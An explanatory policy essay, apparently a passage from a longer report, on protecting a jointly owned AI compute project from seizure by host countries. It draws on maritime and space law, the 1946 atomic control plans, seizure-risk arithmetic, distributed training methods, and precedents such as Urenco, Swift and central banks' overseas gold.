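Putting the data center on a ship would not avoid the need to choose a country. A ship on the high seas is outside every country's territory, but under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea it sails under the flag of one country, which normally has sole jurisdiction over it there. The flag state takes the place of the host and can change the law that applies on board or order the ship into port. A fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast comes under the coastal state's jurisdiction, and within 12 nautical miles that state has full sovereignty.

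The convention gives warships and government ships on non-commercial service complete immunity on the high seas. A founding government could therefore protect a floating center from every other country by owning the ship, but the other founders would then depend on that government alone. The convention leaves open whether ships in the service of the UN or the IAEA may fly the organization's own flag, but this provision would not cover a new AI organization.

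In 2000, HavenCo opened a data center on Sealand, a wartime British fort in the North Sea whose occupants had declared it independent. Britain had already extended its territorial waters far enough to include the fort, but it left the company alone. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, said in 2003 that the family running Sealand had in effect nationalized the business. Sealand had no courts where the company could contest a takeover, and HavenCo went offline a few years later.

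Supplying a ship with power is also difficult. A floating site that drew 100 MW from diesel generators would burn about 600,000 liters a day, so it would need regular tanker deliveries, which a navy could stop. A ship moored near land could use the grid instead, but it would then be in a country's waters again.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. When several states launch one together, they must agree which of them registers it. An international organization can also register satellites if it accepts the registration rules, as the European Space Agency has done. Each partner in the International Space Station registers the parts it supplied and keeps jurisdiction over them. Nine founders could register separate satellites in the same way, so that no single government would have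 legal authority over the whole system.

Police could not enter a data center on a satellite, but its owners would still need a rocket, ground stations and a control room. The governments that host those could cut the connection or take over the controls. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in weapons tests, so they could also destroy a center that they could not seize.

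Orbital data centers are at a very early stage. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 122 MW for its computing equipment, roughly a thousand times what the International Space Station's original solar panels produce. Broken chips would also be hard to replace. If 2 to 5 percent failed each month, as IBM has reported for hardware on the ground, between 29 and 62 percent would still work after two years.

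## Dividing the machines among several countries

Any host can turn against the owners, so they may want to put the chips in several countries. A host that seizes its site then gets only some of the machines, and the owners can keep using the rest. American officials worked out this reasoning for atomic plants in 1946.

### Atomic plants under international ownership

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked a board of consultants to plan international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the chairman of a public power company, led the board, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee above it. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's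 uranium and thorium and every plant able to make material for bombs. Governments and companies could run only safer reactors, under licenses from the authority.

The plants would still stand on some country's territory. The consultants wanted to place them so that no country would fear that its neighbor's plants gave the neighbor an advantage "if it suddenly developed aggressive intentions". They called this a strategic balance. It could not stop a country from seizing its plants, but according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a seizure would give "a clear signal of warlike intent", and the other countries could then respond, alone or together.

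The consultants conceded that siting would be hard, because reactors also produce heat and electricity, and the places that most need the power might be the wrong ones for keeping the balance among countries. They also expected a long transition, during which the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford would stay in place. They told their American readers that if the plan broke down in those years, the United States would be "in a favorable position". MacAskill's proposal to keep half the compute in the United States would have a similar effect. The Soviet Union opposed the version that the United States took to the UN in June 1946, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working, and the authority was never set up.

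Two features of the plan do not carry over to AI. Because the authority would have owned every dangerous plant, the existence of any other plant would have been a warning. Many companies and governments already own AI chips, and owning them is no sign of bad intent. The consultants also thought that a rival with the secret knowledge would still be many years from a bomb, because it would have to build the plants. The equivalent secret in AI is the model's weights, which a thief with ordinary chips could use within hours. A seizure would therefore give the other owners useful warning only if the weights stayed encrypted.

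### The odds with one site and with five

Suppose that every site has a 1 percent chance of seizure each year, close to the higher of the two historical rates for foreign property in developing countries. The chance that at least one seizure happens is

1 − 0.99^(number of sites × number of years)

The chance of at least one seizure over ten years is 9.6 percent for one site. For five equal sites in different countries it is 39.5 percent, assuming that a seizure in one country does not change the odds in the others. Under the same assumption, the chance of losing all five is 0.096 to the fifth power, or about 8 in a million, and the chance of losing three or more is under 1 percent.

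On average, the owners lose 9.6 percent of their machines whether they use one site or five. Dividing the machines replaces a small chance of losing all of them with a large chance of losing a fifth. This suits owners who need the project to survive, but it is worse for protecting anything that must not be seized even once. If every site holds model weights that its host could read, one seizure is enough to leak the model, and that is about four times as likely with five sites as with one.

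The figure of 8 in a million depends entirely on the seizures being independent, and there are several reasons why they might not be:

- A large war could reach several hosts at once or turn them against the same owner.
- A powerful ally could ask all of them for the same thing. The eight founders other than the United States in MacAskill's plan depend on Washington for chips, and most also depend on it for defense.
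- A host that sees its neighbor seize a site may take its own before the owners remove the chips.
- Bostrom's last resort, in which other countries seize the machines on their soil after the United States breaks its promises, makes one seizure the trigger for the rest.

Suppose half of the 1 percent risk of seizure comes from crises in which every host seizes its site, and half from disputes that involve only one country.

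| Over ten years | One site | Five sites, independent | Five sites, half the risk in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one seizure | 9.6% | 39.5% | 26.0% |
| Everything lost | 9.6% | 0.0008% | 4.9% |
| Average share of machines lost | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

If half the risk is common to all the sites, the chance of losing every site is about half what it would be with a single site, a much smaller improvement than if the risks were independent. Amazon's zones in Bahrain, for example, were far enough apart to survive a fire but not a war. Owners should therefore choose hosts with different allies, suppliers and enemies.

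Spreading the machines can also add risk, because the other hosts are riskier than the best one. If the yearly risk of seizure were 0.25 percent in the best country and 1 percent in each of the next four, the expected loss over ten years would be 2.5 percent of the machines with all of them in the best country and 8.1 percent with a fifth in each.

The best argument for dividing the machines, made by Bostrom, is that each host then has less reason to seize its share. In the earlier crisis example, a host gained $42.8 billion by seizing a 500 MW site. If it had only a fifth of the machines, and these gave it a fifth of the chance of a decisive advantage, the machines and the advantage would be worth $10.9 billion to it. Lost income, damage to its reputation and retaliation would cost it $11.0 billion, so it would roughly break even. A fifth of the chips would also take five times as long to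 train a model, which lengthens the breakout time. The calculation assumes that the owners would retaliate as hard over a fifth of the project as over all of it, which the host might doubt.

### Strategic balance in a world full of other chips

The 1946 plan covered every dangerous plant in the world, while a joint AI project would own only some of the chips. In a world with 100 units of compute, for example, the United States might have 60, the other members of the project 5, outsiders 15, and the project itself 20.

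If half of the project's compute is in the United States and Washington seizes it, the United States has 70 units and the other members have 15. If none of it is in the United States, Washington has nothing to seize, but the other members still have only 25 units to its 60. Moving the project abroad reduces the US advantage from about 4.7 times the other members' compute to 2.4 times, which is still far from equal.

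With an even split, a bigger project does not close the gap either. After a seizure, each side has its own national compute plus half of the project, so the difference between them is always the difference in national compute, here 55 units. To reach equality, the United States would have to put some of its own chips into the project and let them leave the country. If it moved x units, the two sides would be equal when

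60 − x = 25 + x

so x is 17.5. Washington would have to give up nearly a third of its national compute, and the project would almost double in size. Forethought's draft treaty does not ask for this. It lists the ability to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership, so national stocks could keep growing beside the project.

These invented numbers are close to published estimates. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at about 5 percent. If the United States gave 15 of its 75 units to the project and other members gave 5, the result would be the example above, with China as the only outsider. This overstates the members' share, since it counts all the compute outside the United States and China as theirs. Such estimates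 are also rough, because many owners do not publish how much compute they have.

Companies own most of the 60 American units, so the comparison assumes that Washington could direct them in a crisis. It probably could, at least in part, under laws like the Defense Production Act. American operators also run some of the machines in other countries, so the members' side is weaker than it looks. Europe's share of world compute may also shrink. The EU announced in 2025 that it would at least triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, but The Future Society notes that, in some projections, world compute grows well beyond threefold by 2030. The most ambitious proposals call for Europe to host 15 percent of the world's AI compute, or more than 50 gigawatts.

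The ten units that the United States would seize matter less to it than to its partners. They would raise its total from 60 units to 70, a gain of 17 percent. If American compute doubled every seven months, as the record for compute at a single site does, the country would add that much in about seven weeks anyway. The partners would drop from 25 units to 15 and lose their part in training the most capable model. Kill switches and divided keys therefore protect the partners against the United States better than the location of the chips does.

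A small host that seized its share of the machines would still have too little compute to dominate anyone. Suppose that a country with 0.1 units of its own hosts a fifth of the project, or 4 units. Seizing them would multiply its compute by 41, but it would still have only about 7 percent of what the United States has. The owners would have more to fear from a single dangerous act, such as adapting the model to design weapons, or from a deal with an outsider. An outsider with 15 units that bought the 4 seized ones would gain 27 percent more compute. If it bought readable weights instead, it could run the project's model on all 15 units it already had. For small hosts, keeping the weights secret therefore matters much more than dividing the chips.

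### Using a model in many places and training it in one

A project can run a finished model in any number of countries. Each site has its own copy, each question goes to one site, and the answer is a short text that an ordinary internet connection can carry. If a host seizes one site, the users move to the others.

Part of training is almost as easy to divide. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Machines in different places can produce the attempts, even if their copy of the model is a few updates old. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with more than 800 participants. Producing the attempts took four times as much compute as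 updating the weights.

Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, is the hard part to divide. At each step, groups of chips process different parts of a batch of text, and each group calculates how its part would change the model's weights. The groups then average their changes, and all of them apply the average before the next step begins. The message they exchange is about as large as the model itself, and they may have to exchange it more than a million times. Within one building, it travels over short, very fast cables. Between countries, distance delays the signal by 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km of fiber, and transmitting the whole message through the cable takes additional time.

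Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fiber network. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 36 times as many as Meta's model. Each training step would take about five seconds, and with links of 6 million gigabits per second the sites could exchange their results in 0.22 seconds, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

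All 23 sites are in one country, but MacAskill's founding countries include Germany, Japan and New Zealand. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200,000 gigabits per second, a thirtieth of what each link would need for this run. A network that circled the world would be about 40,000 km long, and a signal would take 0.2 seconds to travel it. Epoch AI allows 0.25 seconds, which would leave 0.05 seconds to send the message, so the capacity needed on each link would rise nearly fourfold.

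Neighboring countries are much easier to connect. Sites in Switzerland, Austria and Germany would be closer together than many of those in Epoch AI's example. The sites in that example draw on 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, and the 10 percent rule allows sites within that range in Switzerland and Austria. Several small countries could therefore host a training run that none of them could power alone. But neighbors share enemies, trading partners and often electricity, so their sites are also the most likely to fail at the same time.

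### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nvidia ran the largest published test of the usual method, in which the sites exchange results at every step. In 2025 it trained a 340-billion-parameter model in one data center with 3,072 chips, then repeated the run with about 1,500 chips in each of two data centers roughly 1,000 km apart. The divided run was more than 96 percent as fast. A real project would use perhaps a hundred times as many chips. Each step would finish sooner, leaving less time to exchange results without slowing the training, so the project would need much faster links to do as well.

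Chinese organizations are working on the same problem. Developing Telecoms reports that China Telecom has run a field trial on a platform that locates faults within seconds and recovers from them within minutes. According to Gizmodo, the director of a new 55,000 km optical network linking 40 Chinese cities claimed in a state-run newspaper that the network as a whole achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center.

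Google's researchers let the sites exchange results less often. Their method, DiLoCo, has each site train its own full copy of the model for many steps and then share only the total change. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to wait as well:

1. Each site trains continuously on its own share of the text.
2. A central program collects the changes to one small part of the model at a time, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text.
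3. It waits only briefly for late sites. An absent site counts as zero.
4. It sends the updated part back, and each site writes it over its own version without stopping.

In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that failed often, a system split into eight groups spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could drop its failed parts. In real training runs with up to 9 billion parameters, models trained on the divided system did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

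*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Adjusted for model size, that is at least 200 times less bandwidth than in Epoch AI's example. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization, but that method does badly over slow links, so the comparison does not show how much slower the run was than training at a single site.

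The most useful result for joint owners is that training continued after the team cut off whole groups of chips, since a seizure would affect the system in much the same way. If one of five host countries seized its site, the other four could continue the same day with 80 percent of the chips. The owners would have to guard against two dangers that the engineers had no reason to consider. A host that seized the only copy of the central program would interrupt the whole run, so the owners would need a spare in another country. They would also have to lock out the seized site at once, because the host could otherwise send false updates that damage the model, or keep receiving the real ones.

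It is still unclear how well the method works at full size. A 9-billion-parameter model is about 200 times smaller than Meta's. Epoch AI cites earlier results in which going from one group to eight reduced quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computing. Its estimate that 10,000 groups would need six times the computing follows the same curve, which implies that five sites would need about 37 percent more. The 165-day run on 100,000 chips would then take 226 days. The 2026 results are better, but they come from small models and from the team that developed the method.

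Other groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on machines that anyone could contribute or withdraw. The model did about as well as centrally trained models of its size. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest finished runs of this kind had used a thousandth of the computing used to train the biggest models. Governments that can lay their own fiber would start from a much better position.

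Most companies still prefer one large campus when they can get the power. According to Epoch AI, this is because long links between sites can fail, the software is more complicated, and the builders need permits from many authorities. Developers also cannot be sure that the next training method will work across distant sites. Epoch AI expects them to divide their training runs mainly at 10 gigawatts and above, because one place can't supply enough power. A joint project would accept the same drawbacks at a much smaller scale, for political reasons.

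### Keeping any one site from holding the whole model

In all of these methods, every site has a full copy of the weights, even sites that only produce attempts for reinforcement learning, so each new host is another place where the model could leak. The owners could instead divide the model among sites. A large model processes text through a series of layers, so one site can hold the first layers and pass its intermediate results to the next site, which holds the following layers. A host that seized one site would get only part of the model, which could not run alone.

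The company Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, according to Epoch AI, and a 7.5-billion-parameter one with a network of volunteers. Its engineers compressed the traffic between machines up to a hundredfold. They wanted to include machines with too little memory for a whole model, but the same technique would also help owners who distrust the countries hosting their machines. It suits large models too, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, so the links between machines slow training relatively less.

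The weakness is that every part is essential. If each of five sites holds a fifth of the model, the loss of any one stops the work, and over ten years the chance of that was 39.5 percent in the example. The owners could store each part at two sites:

| Site | Parts of the model |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 2 and 3 |
| C | 3 and 4 |
| D | 4 and 5 |
| E | 5 and 1 |

The project could then lose any one site and still have the whole model. Two hosts together would have at most four of the five parts, but some groups of three would have them all. The owners would need an encrypted backup elsewhere, because losing both A and B would mean losing both copies of part 2. A host with two-fifths of the layers might save some computing by training the missing ones around them, so splitting the model protects it less than a good encryption key would.

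A divided model is also slow to use, because it generates one fragment of a word at a time and each fragment has to pass through every site. If the five sites formed a ring with 1,000 km between neighbors, a signal would take 25 milliseconds to go around, which limits an answer to 40 fragments a second. With 5,000 km between neighbors, the limit would be 8. Such speeds are tolerable for research but too slow for many commercial services. The owners could divide only the newest model, the most dangerous one to lose, and keep full copies of older models at every site.

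### CERN's computing grid and Urenco's enrichment plants

For about two decades, CERN has spread its computing over a grid that now connects around 170 computing centers in some 40 countries. The laboratory keeps one copy of the raw data from its detectors, and large national centers hold a second copy between them. The work divides well because computers can analyze each particle collision separately. If one center drops out, another reruns its jobs.

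A joint AI project could run its finished models and its reinforcement learning in much the same way. It could also copy the grid's ownership arrangement, in which each country pays for and owns the machines on its soil. No host has foreign property to seize, and the worst it can do is withdraw. Withdrawal would be more serious for an AI project, because the country would keep its chips and any weights on them.

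Urenco is closer to what the consultants had in mind in 1946. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium together. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities share the rest. Urenco's first plants were in Britain and the Netherlands, and it added one in Germany in 1985 and one in New Mexico in 2010. A committee of the three governments supervises the company, and each government has a veto.

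No host has seized a Urenco plant. Each partner has a plant at home, so none depends entirely on a foreign host, as Iran did with its share of Eurodif. This is weak evidence that hosts would resist the temptation to seize a shared facility, because Britain and the United States already have nuclear weapons, and Germany and the Netherlands rely on the American ones. A centrifuge plant is also more dangerous in a host's hands than an encrypted data center, since engineers could rearrange the centrifuges to make bomb material.

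The European partners supplied the centrifuges for the New Mexico plant on "black box" terms, so the host gets the machines' output but may not open them. Confidential computing would give the owners of an AI center similar protection, with the same weakness against a host that decides to open the machines anyway.

Urenco's worst loss came through an insider, not a seizure. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor to the Dutch partner, where he had access to centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan, which used it to build its enrichment program and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Three governments had divided the plants carefully between them, but each plant and each supplier needed people who could read the designs. An AI project with readable weights at five sites would have to watch five groups of people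 with access to them.

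## Preparing for the loss of a site

Owners who have spread their machines over several countries can keep operating after losing one site, provided they have decided beforehand who does what. They would have no time to decide during a seizure, because a 2-terabyte file of weights can leave the building in under three minutes, while nine governments would need hours to arrange a call.

### Warning signs

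A host that plans to seize a site will often take a visible step first, such as passing a requisition law, refusing visas to the owners' engineers, keeping inspectors out, or moving troops closer. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. The IAEA has been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked the country's nuclear plants in June 2025. Iran says the attacks made the plants unsafe to visit, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021, announced that they were going home, and invaded ten months later.

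Suppose that the risk of seizure is 1 percent a year, and that a given sign appears before 80 percent of seizures but also in 5 percent of ordinary years. In 1,000 years of hosting there would be ten seizures, eight of them preceded by the sign, and about 50 ordinary years in which the sign also appeared. A year with the sign would then have a 14 percent chance of seizure. A second, unrelated sign that was equally reliable would raise the chance to 72 percent, but the true figure would be lower because signs tend to appear together in any period of tension.

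Pausing a $19 billion site that wears out over five years wastes about $73 million of its value a week. If the owners put the harm from a leaked model at $10 billion, a week's pause is worthwhile when the chance of a seizure that week is above 0.7 percent. If the yearly risk is spread evenly, that chance is less than 0.3 percent after one sign and 1.4 percent after two. After one sign, the owners should take only cheap steps, such as holding back new chips, sending a fresh encrypted backup abroad and shortening the chips' licenses from a week to a day. After two, they should pause the site and take the readable weights off the machines.

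### The first hours

The owners need two duty officers on call at all times, in different countries outside the host, who can stop the site together without asking anyone. If armed officials arrive or the site goes silent, the officers should work in this order:

1. Send the stop command and withhold the working key and the next license. They have to do this while the site is still connected.
2. Cut the links to the project's other sites and cancel every password the site uses.
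3. Call each member of staff, and assume that the host controls the passwords and access cards of anyone who does not answer.
4. Secure the camera footage and access records that the site has been sending abroad, since the owners will have to prove what happened.

The staff should have orders not to resist, and none of them should be able to unlock the weights. If the host knows this, it has less reason to detain them.

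The founders should then change the key. Under MacAskill's rule that any six of nine founders can decrypt the weights, a host that seized the site would have the encrypted disks but only one key share. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt a backup and encrypt it again under a new key in which the host has no share. All eight would then destroy their old shares. Even if only four did, just five old shares would remain, including the host's, which is too few to ever decrypt the seized disks.

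The officers should not wait for an explanation before they act. Amazon first described the March 2026 strikes on its Gulf data centers as a localized power problem, and then said that recovery could take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Six months later, Amazon was still repairing the data centers.

### The first weeks

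Amazon also told its customers at once to restore their backups in other regions and send their traffic there (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). Most succeeded (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*), but some customers in Bahrain and the Emirates permanently lost data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

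A joint project that sends an encrypted copy of its model abroad every day would lose at most a day of training. It also needs copies of its code, its training data and a record of the run's progress. Even if the other sites have some spare capacity, the owners should decide in advance which work takes priority. Mike Chapple, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that losing several data centers in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

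In the same weeks, the owners should offer the host a way out, for example by waiving all penalties if it returns the site within 14 days. A minister or general may have acted alone, and the rest of the government may welcome an excuse to reverse the decision.

### Penalties the owners can fix in advance

| Penalty | Can the treaty fix it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of votes | Yes | Members may dispute whether a seizure has happened |
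| Loss of invested capital | Yes, if the owners keep the share register outside the host | It may be small beside the host's gain |
| No more chips or spare parts | Partly, because supplier governments have to cooperate | It fails if the main supplier is the host |
| Forfeiture of the host's property abroad | Only for property the host has pledged beforehand | Immunity protects most of the rest |
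| Force | No, because each government decides at the time | The host may not believe the threat |

The penalties that a treaty can fix most firmly are also the mildest. If a host had paid a tenth of the cost of a $19 billion site, the prospect of losing that $1.9 billion would give it more reason for restraint in a quiet year. It would hardly matter in the earlier crisis example, where the host stood to gain $42.8 billion.

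### Why governments resist automatic punishment

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan for atomic energy to the UN, wanted automatic penalties for violations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) listed five violations that should carry penalties fixed in advance, including the seizure of any plant belonging to the international authority. Baruch estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, so he insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

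Time magazine reported that delegates privately called the veto clause in Baruch's plan unrealistic. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect.

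The Soviet Union had few allies in the UN and could expect to lose most votes on whether it had broken the rules. Dean Acheson, whose committee had produced the original plan, also disliked Baruch's addition. He thought promises of certain punishment added nothing to a treaty and would lose Soviet support.

The IAEA's statute, which governments agreed ten years later, has much milder penalties. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's board "shall" report it to the Security Council, but it only "may" cut off assistance or ask for equipment back. Suspending a member that keeps breaking the rules takes a two-thirds vote. The nearest thing to an automatic penalty is that a member two years behind on its dues loses its vote, unless the other members accept that it could not pay.

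Even a duty to report violations can take a long time to produce sanctions. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran’s Nuclear Program*). It reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first sanctions came that December, 15 months after the finding (NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group). The board made a similar finding in June 2025 and took another 15 months to refer Iran to the Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The referral imposes no sanctions, and Russia and China can veto new ones. A host with 100,000 seized chips could finish a large training run in five months.

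Governments once agreed to a penalty that no veto could stop. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN's old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025. A Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the deal by six months won only four of the 15 votes, according to the UN's *10006th Meeting (PM)*, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

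Russia and China say that the UN sanctions on Iran have lapsed for good. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that their opposition can cripple enforcement, since every country has to apply the sanctions itself. A rule that sets a penalty automatically can't make an unwilling government impose it.

Joint owners could still copy the design. The host would lose its votes and capital after 14 days unless two-thirds of the other members voted to spare it, so one friendly member could not block the penalty. The accused member would have no vote, because the United States could otherwise use its 52 percent of the votes in MacAskill's plan to protect itself. Penalties that each founder can carry out alone, such as refusing to use its key share, need no vote.

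### Return, compensation or abandonment

If the host returns the site after holding it for months, the owners cannot safely switch it straight back on, because the host could have hidden extra hardware in the machines. The German central bank inspected every gold bar it brought home from New York and Paris, and melted down and recast 55 tonnes to check the gold's authenticity and purity, according to a presentation by Thiele (2017), a member of its board. Chips cannot be melted down and recast to check them. The owners might therefore use the site only for models whose weights are already public, or sell it.

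A year after a seizure, money would be worth more to the owners than the return of aging machines. The host agreement should therefore contain a formula for compensation, such as the cost of equivalent new chips on the day of the seizure. Without one, the two sides could take as long to settle as Egypt and the Suez Canal shareholders, who reached agreement in 1958, two years after Egypt nationalized the canal. The agreement should also specify which penalties end when the host pays or leaves, because a host that expects the penalties to continue regardless has little reason to do either.

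If the host refuses, the owners should treat the site as lost, ask the manufacturer to stop supporting the chips there, and replace the host's share of the budget. With five equal members, the other four would each have to pay a quarter more.

### Exchanging hostages

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that two parties who cannot rely on courts can support a deal by giving each other hostages, meaning things the giver would lose by cheating. His examples included oil companies that supplied each other in different regions, so that each depended on the other. He warned that the holder may be tempted to keep the hostage. He therefore advised that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the plainer one, because the other side is less likely to want to keep her.

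AI chips make a poor hostage by this test because they are useful to whoever holds them. An encrypted backup is better, because its owner needs it and its holder can't read it. One section of a divided model is also better, as long as the holder can't easily train the missing sections.

Gold stored abroad already works as a hostage, although nobody intended it to. Germany's 3,350 tonnes were worth €395 billion at the end of 2025, and 1,236 tonnes of that were in New York, according to dpa-AFX's *Dank Preisrallye* (2026). The New York share was therefore worth about €146 billion. If Germany hosted some of MacAskill's machines and seized them, the United States could freeze gold worth several times what the host gained in the crisis example. But Germany holds no comparable American asset, so the arrangement doesn't protect it against an American seizure.

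A government that holds a hostage can also use it as pressure in unrelated disputes. President Trump's threats over Greenland early in 2026 led to calls in Germany to bring its gold home from the United States, which the president of the central bank rejected. Exchanging hostages therefore suits members of similar size who have few disputes. It would do least to restrain a government that thought AI would decide a war, since that government might gladly give up its gold.

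### Leaving before a crisis

Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, used to store copies of its messages in both Europe and the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury ordered Swift's American branch to hand over some of them, and Swift said it had to comply under American law. Newspapers revealed this in June 2006. In February 2007, members of the European Parliament called on Swift to stop copying European data to its American site or to move that site outside American jurisdiction, according to DatacenterDynamics.

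Swift's board approved a redesign in principle in mid-2007 (Swift's *New structure to expand network capabilities*). Swift then chose Switzerland for a new center, partly for its data protection law, at a one-off cost of €150 million, including changes elsewhere (Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones*). Since the beginning of 2010, messages between European banks have stayed in Europe. The move took about three and a half years from the newspaper reports and two and a half from the board's first approval.

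The move did not end American access to Swift's data. The United States asked to keep that access, according to Agence Europe, and an agreement between the EU and the United States took effect on 1 August 2010. The agreement lets the Treasury request data stored at Swift's European center, according to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, but exempts ordinary euro transfers. Owners who leave a host country can face the same demand at the new site if the two countries are allies.

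West Germany stored much of its gold in New York, London and Paris during the Cold War to protect it from the Soviet Union, according to DW's *German gold, home at last* (2017). The public grew uneasy about this during the euro crisis, according to Malay Mail (2017). Between 2013 and 2017 the Bundesbank brought home 300 tonnes from New York and 374 from Paris, finishing three years early. The transfers started slowly, with 37 tonnes in the first year and 216 in 2016, according to the Bundesbank (2017). It moved at most 111 tonnes from New York in a single year, and at that rate moving the 1,236 tonnes still there would take about 11 years.

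Other central banks have moved gold faster by selling it in one place and buying it in another. Between March and August 2026 the Dutch central bank moved 86 tonnes out of the United States and Canada. Kitco News' *Dutch central bank moves 86 tonnes of gold* (2026) reports that the bank sold about 59 tonnes in New York and bought the same amount in London, so it had to ship only 27. France did the same with 129 tonnes, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Deutschland lagert die Hälfte seines Goldes im Ausland* (2026). The owners of a data center could likewise sell their chips in the host country and buy others elsewhere, but the new chips would need a building with a large power supply, whereas gold needs only a vault.

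These cases suggest rough times for moving a data center in peacetime:

| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Copying encrypted weights and code | Minutes to days |
| Running finished models on spare machines elsewhere | Days to weeks |
| Removing 100,000 chips | About three months |
| Agreeing to leave and choosing a new country | About a year |
| Building a new site | Up to two years |

A full move would take about three years, close to the time Swift took. If the owners already had an empty building with power in another country, the move might take six months.

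The owners could also leave gradually by sending every new chip somewhere else. If the project's compute doubled every seven months, as the record for compute at a single site does, the old host's share would fall from 100 percent to 30 percent in a year and 3 percent in three years. If it doubled only once a year, the share would be 50 percent after one year and about 13 percent after three. The host would notice, and it would have more reason to seize what was left because it would have fewer future benefits to protect. The owners should therefore remove the readable weights before they stop the deliveries.

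### How the plan can fail

A host will ignore a threat if the owners would lose more by carrying it out than they could gain. The eight other founding countries in MacAskill's proposal would not attack the United States over a data center, so a clause about force would not impress Washington. A threat to stop renewing the chips' licenses would be more believable, because the partners would lose little beyond the machines already taken from them. They could make it more believable still by shutting down the site for an hour once a year as a drill, which would also reveal faults in the off switch.

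Some penalties hurt the members who impose them. Ending support for a seized site could cut off hospitals and ministries in other member countries that still rely on it. A government that freezes a host's reserves may also frighten other depositors. John Plassard, a bank analyst, warned that if more central banks followed the Dutch in moving gold out of the United States, it could damage confidence in the country (Gulf News' *Dutch shift 86 tonnes of gold from US, Canada to UK*). Members should prefer penalties that do them almost no harm, such as denying the host every later version of the model.

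A false alarm can also do serious damage. When Turkey cut the power to Incirlik air base in 2016, the first hours could have looked like an attempt to take the American nuclear bombs stored there. In a similar false alarm, a data center whose chips ran on week-long licenses would lose a few days of work, but an automatic order to destroy the chips would leave it with none. Penalties imposed by mistake are also dangerous, because a host that has already lost its votes, its capital and its future chips has little left to lose by seizing the site.
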